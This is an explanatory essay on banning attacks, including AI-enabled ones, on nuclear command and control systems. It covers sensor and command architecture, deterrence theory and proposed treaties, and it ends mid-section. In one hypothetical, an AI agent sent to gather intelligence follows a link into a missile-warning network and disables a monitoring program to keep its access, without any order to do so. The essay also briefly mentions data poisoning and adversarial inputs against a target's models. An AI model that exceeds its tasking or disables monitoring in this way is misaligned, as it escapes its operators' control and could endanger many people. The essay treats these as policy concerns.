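# Banning AI attacks on nuclear command and control

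## Nuclear command systems and how AI could interfere with them

A nuclear command system is the set of sensors, communications, facilities, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and control its nuclear weapons. Military writers call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Every nuclear-armed state has one and none publishes a full description, though the United States has disclosed much more about its system than China has.

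Nuclear command systems have become a subject for arms control because a state that sees its own system failing in a crisis may fire early, fearing that it will soon be unable to retaliate. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make such failures easier to cause, on purpose or by accident. Whether states should prohibit attacks on these systems depends a good deal on how the systems work.

### From the first warning to the launch order

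*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the American system would work during a hypothetical large-scale first strike. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors would probably give the first sign of a launch, and ground radars would pick up the missiles later in flight. Because any one sensor can be wrong, the Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. It has reason to be careful, because a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 both produced false warnings of a Soviet attack and pushed American nuclear forces to a higher alert.

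Officers then assess the warning in a series of conferences over secure lines. They evaluate the sensor data in an early conference, and the 1979 alarm went no further than this stage. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and review the possible responses. The conferences link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces.

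In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A nearby aide carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses a prepared option or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre turns that choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order sent over several radio and satellite paths at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to launch a weapon. Bombers can still be recalled after launch, unlike ballistic missiles.

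Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. To launch before the warheads land, the president has to fit every step from detection to order into that time. Neighbouring states have far less time. In May 2025 India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, as Su, Wan and colleagues recount in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

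A state can decide in advance when it would respond to a nuclear missile attack. Under a launch-on-warning posture, it can launch in the minutes after sensors report incoming missiles and before those missiles land. It can also wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack before retaliating. The United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these options its plans favour. A state that intends to launch on warning depends on its sensors being right.

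The whole design follows what American planners call the always/never rule: weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire without that order. These two demands are in tension. Electronic locks on most American warheads support the "never" requirement. Planners designed them to slow the process down so that people have a last chance to check it. To meet the "always" requirement, a senior officer aboard a command aircraft can direct nuclear operations if the posts on the ground fail, so more than one person may be able to give the order. Britain prepares for a loss of all communication by having the prime minister write letters of instruction to the captains of its missile submarines. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

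Interference can break either half of the "always/never" rule. Cutting the link to a submarine could stop an authorised launch order from getting through, and feeding false missile tracks into a warning centre could prompt a launch in response to an attack that isn't happening.

### The parts, and how countries differ

The main American parts, with the weak points that Hays identifies, are these:

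| Part | American examples | Task | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System | Detect launches by their heat | A few large satellites, exposed to anti-satellite weapons |
| Ground radars | Sites in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota | Confirm and track missiles in flight | Gap in coverage to the south |
| Fixed command posts | Pentagon command centre; Raven Rock, Pennsylvania; Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado | Assess warnings, hold conferences, send orders | Fixed locations, close together in a few areas |
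| Command aircraft | E-4B and E-6B | Take over if ground posts fail; the E-6B can also launch land-based missiles | Need airbases, refuelling and safe airspace |
| Communications satellites | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Carry orders worldwide despite jamming | Conventional forces use them too, and use them more |
| Submarine links | Very-low-frequency radio, including a long wire that the E-6B trails behind it | Reach submarines that stay submerged | Hard to maintain in combat |

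The table simplifies the system. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems. A much larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear system.

China's government publishes principles but few operational details about its nuclear command system. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) takes its fullest account of that system from a study prepared for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely pass from the Central Military Commission, which heads the armed forces, straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands in between. Command decisions come from a joint operations centre in Beijing, with further posts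 underground, on the road or in the air. China also appears to be building a layered warning network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars that can detect stealth aircraft. The network would send its data to joint theatre command posts.

China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but this does not rule out a fast response to an attack already under way. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese rocket force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons land, and US officials see China's new missile silos as a sign that it is moving toward launch on warning. Su and colleagues report both claims. They also say that outside analysts describe the Russian and American postures as either launch on warning or launch under attack, two terms that writers often confuse.

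Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, links nuclear use to the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches and to harm to critical state or military infrastructure. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported American missiles that did not exist.

The term "NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) means different things in different countries. According to Su and colleagues, in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, whereas Americans use it for the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore sign a pledge about NC3 with different systems in mind.

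### Four kinds of interference

An attack disrupts, damages or deceives a system, whereas spying takes information and leaves the system running. An intruder who is spying might copy plans or map how a warning network connects to other networks.

Disruption means stopping part of the system from working, for example by jamming a satellite link, wiping a computer, flooding a network with traffic or bombing a radar. Hays sees growing exposure to cyber operations where old equipment connects to new. Much of the American system ran on analogue technology that some modern attacks cannot affect. Its digital replacements are faster, but they expose the older equipment to malware and false signals.

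Deception leaves the system running on false data. A warning centre might see missiles that do not exist, or miss real ones. Shanahan describes a version aimed at people instead of machines, where an adversary fabricates audio or video of political or military leaders making statements in a crisis. Deception can do more harm than disruption because operators may not realise that anything is wrong, as they would if their screens went blank.

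An intruder may also gain access for later use, for example by hiding software in a network or stealing a password. This is an intrusion (unauthorised access to a network, whether for spying or for attack), but it damages nothing until someone uses the access. The same access can be used for spying in peacetime and sabotage in war, so whoever discovers it learns little about its purpose.

In practice, the four would probably occur together. Hays's imagined crisis begins with months of cyber operations that map weaknesses in the American system. Intruders then try to degrade NATO's military communications, while satellites detect ambiguous heat that might mean missiles are preparing to launch. No missile has launched yet, but American officers must already work out which of these signs belong to one plan. The scenario is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it does show how little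 of the trouble needs to come from an outright attack on the nuclear system.

### What "AI attack" can mean

People use the phrase for three different things, and a rule written for one of them may miss the other two.

In the most familiar kind of AI attack, people use AI as a tool. A military hacking unit might have a model search a communications terminal's software for flaws and write code to exploit them. Humans still choose the target and give the order. Su and colleagues describe AI in this role as a force multiplier for cyber operations against nuclear command systems before a launch. People can also use AI in physical attacks. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones, which it used on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, damaged Russian early-warning radar sites.

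An unordered attack is one that an AI system starts without any human deciding to attack that target. It would likely come from an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and operates other software with little supervision. For example, an intelligence service might tell an agent to collect data from an opponent's military networks. The agent might then find a connection into a missile-warning network, follow it, and disable a monitoring program there to keep its access, even though nobody had decided to interfere with missile warning.

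Shanahan expects militaries to find it far harder to enforce limits on advanced agents than to direct them toward a task. He was writing about agents that a state might let into its own nuclear enterprise, but the problem looks at least as hard for agents in someone else's networks, where their operators know less about how systems are connected. A prohibition on attacks that no one ordered would depend on solving that problem or keeping agents out of such networks altogether.

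The remaining sense concerns AI that the target itself has installed. An attacker who corrupts the data a model learns from can skew what it later reports, a technique called data poisoning. An attacker can also craft inputs that mislead a model after it has been trained. Su and colleagues stress that these models are opaque, so operators who cannot trace how a model reached its conclusion may not notice that someone has tampered with it. A person with access to the right files could carry out such an attack without using AI, but the target must have AI in its system or close enough to influence it.

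### Where AI is already in use

There is some dispute over how much AI nuclear command systems contain that an attacker could manipulate. Mishra and Reiner (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. They include rule-based software that identifies missile launches in sensor data, programs that predict equipment failures, and Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the North American air defence command. The Pathfinder example dates back to a 2021 news report. Each of these tools does one narrow job, and in early warning, human operators validate what the software reports.

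Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. American warning satellites have used it since the 1970s if the term includes fixed rules for recognising the heat of a missile, but there is little public evidence that modern learned models are used to shape advice to a president. Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit decision to bring AI into the system's critical decision points.

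Shanahan's statement looks too strong about intentions, though. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). He also promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner point out that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not mentioned AI.

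Evidence on specific equipment is patchier. Saalman surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports. She lists the US Air Force's nuclear communications equipment among the places where AI may already help with diagnostics, along with Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. Four months earlier, Su and colleagues, including Saalman, had written that nobody had yet directly linked AI to China's efforts to build up its early warning. Because the Chinese government confirms so little, the Chinese examples are best treated as indications.

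AI could also interfere less visibly, through the systems that surround nuclear command and control. Shanahan considers it all but certain that AI will enter these intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and information networks, and he warns that leaders may not know when it has shaped the information they receive. An attacker could then distort a nuclear decision without tampering with any system labelled NC3.

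In the best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not prohibit either country from attacking the other's command systems.

### Four views on what to do

Supporters of a general ban would prohibit all attacks on nuclear command systems, with or without AI and whoever orders them. Supporters of a narrow ban would prohibit only AI attacks that no human ordered. Others want to keep the option to attack, because disabling an enemy's command system might reduce the number of nuclear weapons that reach their own country. A fourth group would prioritize protection over a ban, and have each state make its own system hard to break into and able to work when damaged, whatever its rivals promise.

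## How fear of losing nuclear weapons can lead to their use

The case for a ban starts from the worry that leaders may fire their nuclear weapons early because they fear losing the ability to use them. Strategists call this use-them-or-lose-them pressure. A crisis is stable when neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and many analysts expect attacks on command systems to undermine that stability. American strategists worked out most of the reasoning between the late 1950s and the 1980s. It is more complicated than the phrase "use them or lose them" suggests, and one of its founders found that fear does not always create more fear, although people assume it does.

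### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. He examined the idea that a small chance of attack grows as each side fears the other's fear. The version later printed in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar might shoot because he expects the householder to think that.

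Schelling tested this with a simple game. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it alone attacks, −0.5 if only the other side attacks, and 0 if both do. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through a mistake or irrationality, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% on each side, waiting scores an average of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the other does better by attacking. The side with the higher chance can foresee this, so both attack.

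The danger either stays at the original 20% or jumps straight to certainty. If both people in the dark house know the odds and see that they don't justify shooting, neither needs to fear that the other will shoot out of fear.

Schelling did find the spiral when he assumed instead that the householder acts from nerves and is more likely to shoot the more frightened he becomes. The burglar sees this and gets more nervous too, which frightens the householder further. A divided cabinet can behave similarly, because more of its members may vote to strike first as an enemy attack seems more likely.

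Calm decision-makers can get into the same spiral if they depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. On a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack may reasonably demand less evidence before it responds, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. This puts its opponent in more danger, and the opponent may then demand less evidence too.

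Both sides could gain by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive, but Schelling noted that neither can check how long the other's officers will wait to be sure an attack is real. He suggested that a state might instead visibly limit its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. Tampering with that system has the opposite effect, because operators who no longer trust their sensors will either miss more real attacks or act on more false alarms.

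### Why a few command posts can matter more than hundreds of missiles

Second-strike ability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, depends on how many weapons survive and whether anyone can still order their launch. Cold War analysts paid most attention to how many weapons would survive a surprise attack.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, thought that American planners had neglected this problem. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair (1985) concluded that American command and communications were too weak for effective retaliation and that this weakness invited a pre-emptive Soviet strike. Blair (2014) later described declassified top-secret studies, obtained by the writer Eric Schlosser, which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American political and military leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Strategists call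 this decapitation. Soviet leaders were exposed to the same kind of attack, for which the Titan II missile was the main American weapon, according to Blair.

*NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press 2019) estimates that an attacker trying to destroy the modern United States' nuclear delivery systems would need to hit about 500 targets: some 450 missile silos, a few dozen launch control centres, at least three airfields, two submarine bases and several warhead stores. It estimates that the country has only a few dozen critical command nodes. The 500 targets do not include submarines at sea, which are very hard to find, but their crews also need to receive an order.

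This comparison can mislead because Press does not list the nodes or show that losing them would disable the whole system, and the United States has command aircraft and several communication paths to guard against that. He makes a stronger case about poorer nuclear states, which can afford fewer protected or mobile command posts. He also notes that he and other researchers had usually modelled attacks on missiles, bombers and submarines alone, even though real war plans probably focus heavily on command.

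Even partial damage to a command system could help an attacker, because some weapons might delay warning, decisions or orders while others destroy missiles before they can launch. An attack that only slows a command system can therefore look like the start of a disarming strike. Hermann, writing about Soviet-American crises in the late 1980s, thought even sabotage or jamming might disrupt the superpowers' systems.

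A weak command system tempts both sides to strike first. An enemy may hope to strike without suffering effective retaliation, as Blair feared the Soviet Union might. The state with the weak system may also want to strike before it loses control. Ashton Carter, who later became US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that superpower command systems could "fear their vulnerability so much that they take seriously the need to strike first". *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes his warning in its account of the theory. Each side therefore has some interest in the safety of its opponent's command system. Hermann reported that experts generally agreed stability would improve if both superpowers trusted their command systems to survive an attack.

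### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes three ways these fears could lead to nuclear use: deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accidents.

In deliberate escalation, leaders use nuclear weapons as part of their strategy, for example to avoid losing a war or to force an enemy to back down. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is approaching. Schneider thinks that a small added worry about the vulnerability of its command system would be enough to push such a state to escalate. She also argues that highly centralised command nodes, which make a network more efficient, can create incentives for deliberate escalation.

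In inadvertent escalation, leaders also choose to escalate, but they are responding to something their opponent did not intend as a nuclear threat. In a 1982 article on NATO's northern flank, the political scientist Barry Posen described it as "the unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war". Leaders might wrongly believe that conventional attacks are preparing the way for a counterforce strike, which would target their nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Or they might correctly see that the attacks are wearing down their nuclear forces, even though the attacker does not intend this.

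Press explains how American methods of war could lead an enemy to use nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. Almost every major US operation since 1991 has opened with air and missile strikes on targets such as air-defence radars, military communications and leadership. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the same strikes could kill people with a role in nuclear decisions. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, satellites or networks, which is known as entanglement. Even where the networks are separate, intelligence officers may mistake a building's purpose, or damage to one network may spread to another.

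In accidental use, the state does not decide to use nuclear weapons. For example, a crew might misunderstand an order, or a safety mechanism might fail.

An accident by one state can lead to inadvertent escalation by another. Suppose an AI agent attacks another state's missile-warning computer without orders. The attack is an accident for the state that runs the agent. If the victim's leaders conclude that an attack is coming and launch their missiles, their choice is deliberate but based on a misunderstanding.

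### When striking first looks like the smaller loss

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, set out the condition for choosing to strike first in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He compared what a government could expect from striking with what it could expect from waiting.

In a simple version, peace has a value of zero. Let p be the chance that leaders give to an imminent enemy attack. Let L1 be their loss if they strike first, including the damage from retaliation, and let L2 be their loss if the enemy strikes first. Striking costs L1. Waiting costs L2 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × L2. Striking first is the smaller expected loss only if L1 < p × L2, or:

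p > L1/L2

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". For example, if L1 is 60 and L2 is 100, the threshold is 0.6. If striking first would be just as bad as suffering the first strike, the threshold is 1, and leaders would have no reason to pre-empt even an attack they were certain was coming.

In this version, the loss from striking first is the same whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Schelling's more general condition allows it to differ. It compares p/(1 − p) with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly holding back. When L1 is the same in both cases, the two conditions give the same answer.

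An attack on a command system could make leaders think a nuclear strike is more likely, because they would expect a disarming strike to begin with their sensors and communications. It could also increase the harm they expect from being struck first, because a state that can no longer direct its forces has more to lose if nuclear strikes follow. Ellsberg noted that an enemy's ability to exploit weak warning systems worsens the outcome for the side struck first.

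The same attack might also raise L1, because a state with broken communications would struggle to carry out its own first strike. The pressure should therefore be greatest when leaders still have control but expect to lose it soon.

Weapons can have these effects before anyone uses them. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would have added little to American retaliation but been much more useful in an American first strike. Deploying them would have given Soviet leaders more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack.

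Secret access to an enemy's command network also gives a government a reason to act first, especially if it must use that access before the enemy finds and removes it. A government that suspects its rival of having such access may be readier to strike in a crisis, even if its own command system still works perfectly.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A government discovers an intrusion in its missile-warning network. It believes that it would see such an intrusion with a chance of 0.9 if an attack were imminent and 0.1 if not, since rivals also break in to spy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

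new p = (0.9 × old p) / (0.9 × old p + 0.1 × (1 − old p))

In a quiet period, the government might start by estimating a 1% chance of imminent attack. Its updated estimate would then be 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. In a crisis it might start at 20%, and its updated estimate would be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

| Situation | Before the discovery | After the discovery | If the threshold is 0.6 | If the threshold is 0.8 |
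|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1% | About 8% | Wait | Wait |
| Crisis | 20% | About 69% | Strike first | Wait |

The same intrusion leads to very different results because the government was already much more worried in the crisis. Damage could change the decision even without more evidence. Suppose L1 is 80 and L2 is 100, so the threshold is 80% and the government waits at 69%. If the intruder then disables communications and L2 rises to 133, the threshold falls to about 60% and the formula favours striking first.

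The example also depends heavily on how often rivals spy. If the government had a 0.5 chance of finding an intrusion when no attack was coming, the discovery would raise its crisis estimate of an attack from 20% to only about 31%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real nuclear crisis, and it's hard to imagine leaders calculating them with only minutes to decide. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it separates two questions that "use them or lose them" combines: how likely an attack is, and how much worse it would be to wait for it.

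### Other reactions to a vulnerable command system

Striking first is the most extreme of four reactions. Leaders who fear for their command system could also launch on warning, delegate launch authority or automate parts of the system. These other three make retaliation more certain but leave fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Launching on warning lets leaders send the order before enemy warheads destroy their command posts. According to Lewis (2007), Blair argued that the limits of American command performance pushed the country strongly toward this posture in practice, even though official policy was not to rely on it. Blair's 1985 book instead set a long-term goal of delaying retaliation by at least 24 hours. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) proposed removing both first use and launch on warning from the president's options and building a command system robust enough to retaliate after an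 attack.

Launch on warning is also an especially poor defence against an attacker who tampers with the sensors it depends on.

Another option is predelegation, in which leaders authorise subordinate commanders in advance to launch if an attack kills those leaders or cuts them off. Blair's 2014 article mentions declassified documents that set out terms on which successive US presidents granted conditional launch authority. Press explains that a state that disperses its missiles may have to do something similar, because if only the top leaders can launch, an attacker can still disarm the dispersed force by killing them. But the risk of an unauthorised launch rises as more people gain the ability to launch. In a cyber attack, a commander who loses contact with the capital also may not know whether the capital has been destroyed or only the connection has failed.

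A state may also automate some of its warning, communications or launch procedures. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect the states most worried about their second-strike ability to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Automation can pass on orders reliably when communications are poor, but it can also fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and operators may trust it when they should rely on their own judgement. Horowitz and colleagues add that a government fearing a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control.

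In war games run by Schneider and colleagues, vulnerabilities in nuclear command and control encouraged predelegation and automation without creating an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons. They say these measures may reduce the pressure to strike first, but also reduce safety and control.

Defensive measures can also alarm the other side. Press warns that moving missiles out of their bases or switching on wartime communications may look like preparation for a nuclear attack, and the opponent may then strike first. This resembles the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which uncertainty about whether weapons are for attack or defence can lead to war even between states satisfied with the status quo.

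### Why leaders might still wait

Leaders have good reasons not to strike first, even when their command system is failing. They would start a nuclear war to avoid one that might never come, against an opponent who could probably retaliate. The expected retaliation makes L1 very large in the formula.

Submarines strengthen this objection. Ellsberg listed Polaris missile submarines among the weapons that would raise the critical risk, because an enemy could not count on destroying them in a surprise attack. A state with its own submarines also has less reason to launch quickly, as long as it can eventually get an order to them. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

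An attacker also could not count on escaping retaliation by killing the enemy's leaders, because they may already have delegated launch authority, as US presidents did under certain conditions. The retaliation might be uncoordinated, but the attacker would still have to fear it.

Waiting also keeps peace possible, so an advantage in striking first does not by itself make a crisis unstable. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable despite first-strike advantages, and identified four general conditions that ensure stability. He accepted, however, that a pre-emptive strike may seem "the least of evils" if there is an advantage in going first and war looks likely enough.

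The simple formula also includes only two choices for leaders. In a real crisis, they could contact the other government, offer a concession or stand down some of their forces. If this would do them less harm than a nuclear first strike and make an enemy attack unlikely, it would be the better choice even with p above the threshold. Dan Reiter argued in a 1995 article, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, which gives this view some support. But no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so the historical record can't show how leaders would behave if their nuclear command system were failing.

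Mutual deterrence may also encourage interference that puts it at risk. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* quotes Jervis's view that the safer two rivals are from all-out nuclear war, the less stable their relations become in smaller conflicts. Leaders confident that nobody will start a nuclear war may feel freer to break into military networks, including some that nuclear forces use.

Leaders can feel use-them-or-lose-them pressure without expecting to win a nuclear war. A leader who expects disaster whether they launch or wait may still think launching would be less disastrous. The argument for restraint is therefore weaker against this pressure than against the idea that leaders would calmly start a nuclear war because they expected to win it.

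Leaders may also feel this pressure well before they lose the ability to retaliate. Press notes that Pakistan, North Korea and Russia rely on nuclear weapons to offset stronger conventional forces. To use a few of them during a war, a government has to know what is happening on the battlefield and which of its nuclear forces have survived, plan and order a limited strike, judge the result and still be able to negotiate. Retaliating against a fixed list of targets requires much less. Moderate damage to command systems could therefore prevent the limited strikes a government was relying on, while leaving it able to retaliate against fixed targets. The government might respond by using nuclear weapons early, or by raising alert levels and delegating launch authority.

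Delegation and error weaken the objection further, because the person who starts a nuclear war may not realise they are starting one. A commander with predelegated authority might fire because he wrongly believes that his government is dead. A president might order what she thinks is retaliation because a warning centre has reported missiles that don't exist. Neither has to believe that anyone can win a nuclear war.

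## The case for a ban, general or narrow

If fear for their command systems can push leaders into nuclear war, an obvious remedy is for states to promise not to attack each other's systems. Experts have proposed such a promise in several forms since at least 2014, at first with little attention to AI. Most of the proposals would forbid less than the phrase "a ban on attacks" suggests.

### Keeping hackers out

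Danzig (2014), a former US secretary of the navy, came to the idea in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* through a more general worry that the United States depended on digital systems it could not fully secure. He wrote in the executive summary, which Just Security reproduces in *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, that defences can never give complete protection and that users commonly buy less security than they could get.

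Danzig argued that doubts about the computers behind command and warning also weaken nuclear deterrence. Under mutually assured destruction, each side refrains from attacking because it is certain that the other could retaliate. Such doubts make everyone less certain, a result Danzig called "mutually unassured destruction". He wanted the United States to assess how much certainty had been lost. If there had been a loss, he wanted it to tell China and Russia that all three countries were becoming less secure, and then seek agreements to refrain from cyber intrusions into nuclear command, control and warning systems.

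The word "intrusions" includes spying. *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China* (Marks, 2014) reported the same recommendation as a deal to rule out cyberattacks. That is a weaker promise, because a government could keep it while its spies copied files from a rival's warning network. Neither version would prohibit physical attacks, such as bombing a radar.

American and Russian experts later discussed a similar rule in meetings that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, held in 2020 and 2021. The resulting paper, *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), offers both governments options for avoiding a nuclear crisis that starts with a cyberattack. One option is to refrain from interfering with nuclear weapons and related systems, including those used for command and warning.

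In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) examined a promise between the United States and China. Under the main option, each government would formally commit not to make any cyber intrusion into the core of the other's nuclear command system. The paper came out of a four-year project by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

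They suggested three ways to decide what belongs to the core. The two sides could agree on a general description, or each could give the other a list of protected parts. The third option is to reveal nothing in advance. A state that found the other's intruders in a core system would say so, and the intruders would have to leave at once. The third option would avoid showing a rival how the system is laid out, though each complaint would reveal which intrusions the victim can detect.

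However, the participants disagreed about the commitment. The Chinese participants generally welcomed it, while the American experts largely thought it inadvisable or impractical. Levite and colleagues kept it as an idea for both governments to study rather than jointly calling for a ban. They also described a weaker promise to require approval from a country's senior leaders for any cyber operation against a nuclear command system. This would still allow attacks, but no hacking unit could start one on its own authority.

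### Adding AI, radars and people

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) made AI central to the idea of a ban. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It followed three years of talks among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to the framework, the pressure to launch quickly comes from states' attempts to destroy or badly weaken each other's nuclear deterrents.

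Under its main clause, these five states would not develop, deploy or use AI in nuclear command systems "with the intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" to another party's nuclear capabilities. A list under the clause also bans deliberately creating poisoned datasets and carrying out cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or critical crisis communication channels. Protecting the channels makes sense because a government that has just lost its warning data will badly need to talk to its rival.

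The wording leaves two large gaps. The line on cyberattacks doesn't mention AI but appears under a heading about offensive AI, so a state that hacked a command post without AI could claim the line didn't apply. The main clause also depends on intent. If an AI agent disables a warning computer that nobody told it to attack, its government can truthfully say it intended no harm. The line on cyberattacks has no intent condition, so it might still cover the incident. The framework is a policy brief, not a treaty text, so negotiators could fix both gaps.

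The most far-reaching proposal is the "Treaty on the NC3" in *Attacking the Brain* (Iore, 2025). Iore, a graduate student and former Swiss Army officer, would have the treaty protect everything with a role in nuclear command, whether on the ground, in space or in a computer network. States would promise not to attack or sabotage early-warning radars, not to attack or disrupt the relevant networks, and not to target key personnel or procedures for attack or surveillance. Iore does not mention AI, but his rules would apply whether or not an attacker used it.

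Iore compares the current situation to a group of people who have agreed not to hit each other but remain free to blind each other. This overstates the protection in existing law. New START, the US-Russian treaty that he says regulated nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, limited the number of weapons but did not forbid attacks on them. Deterrence discouraged those attacks. His proposed treaty would therefore give command systems a legal protection that the missiles did not have under New START.

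Iore accepts that distrust makes a binding treaty impossible for now. He would begin with unofficial talks and hotlines, and perhaps one country acting alone, as in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991. Some critics say that command systems are too secret, and too mixed up with civilian uses, for any agreement to cover them. He answers that states have already regulated dual-use goods, for example in the chemical and biological weapons conventions, though he concedes that critics may doubt how well those conventions work.

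That answer is incomplete. The chemical and biological conventions ban turning dual-use materials into weapons, whereas Iore wants to protect dual-use equipment from attack. In a conventional war, his treaty might require a state to spare a satellite guiding the enemy's ordinary forces, because it also carried nuclear orders.

### Why the rule should be general

Supporters of a general ban focus on the target of an attack. A warning centre is just as blind after a bombing as after a cyberattack, and its officers may not know whether a commander or software chose when to attack. Their leaders can feel the same pressure to launch early in either case. A ban on one method would also leave an attacker free to use another.

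If Danzig was right about defences, no country can make its command system safe without some restraint from its rivals. He also gave Americans a selfish reason to want an agreement. He expected that the United States would probably not keep dominating technological competitions as it had for decades, and a country that expects its lead to shrink has more to gain from a rule that protects everyone.

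A flat prohibition might also help with a problem inside governments. Levite and colleagues point out that the officials who run nuclear command and those who run cyber operations usually work in separate, secret compartments. Senior leaders may not know what dangers one group is creating for the other. Under a flat prohibition, hacking units would have to find out which networks were nuclear before entering them, and someone would be held accountable for mistakes.

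It is harder to decide whether the ban should include spying. One argument for including it is that victims have trouble telling spying from an attack. Acton, a co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, lists mistaking espionage for a cyberattack among the main routes to escalation, along with malware that spreads by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. A ban on spying would also remove the hidden access that a government is tempted to use before its rival finds it.

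But governments have good reasons to spy on nuclear command systems. Levite and colleagues call early-warning intelligence especially desirable, because it could show whether a rival is preparing to strike. In a crisis, a government that can see no strike is coming has less reason to panic.

A ban on spying could backfire if states only partly obeyed it. In the invented crisis from the previous section, with a 20% chance of imminent attack and a threshold of 60%, a government that discovered an intrusion would wait if harmless intrusions were common but strike first if they were rare.

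Suppose that a ban cut the chance of finding a harmless intrusion from 0.5 to 0.1. The government would find intrusions less often, but it would now strike first when it found one. In 8% of such crises (0.8 × 0.1), it would do so when no attack was coming, whereas before the ban it would have waited every time. If the ban cut the chance to 0.01, that share would fall to 0.8%. The calculation leaves out any effect of the ban on trust between the two sides, but it gives supporters of a general ban a reason to exclude spying unless they expect very high compliance.

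### Only people may start an attack

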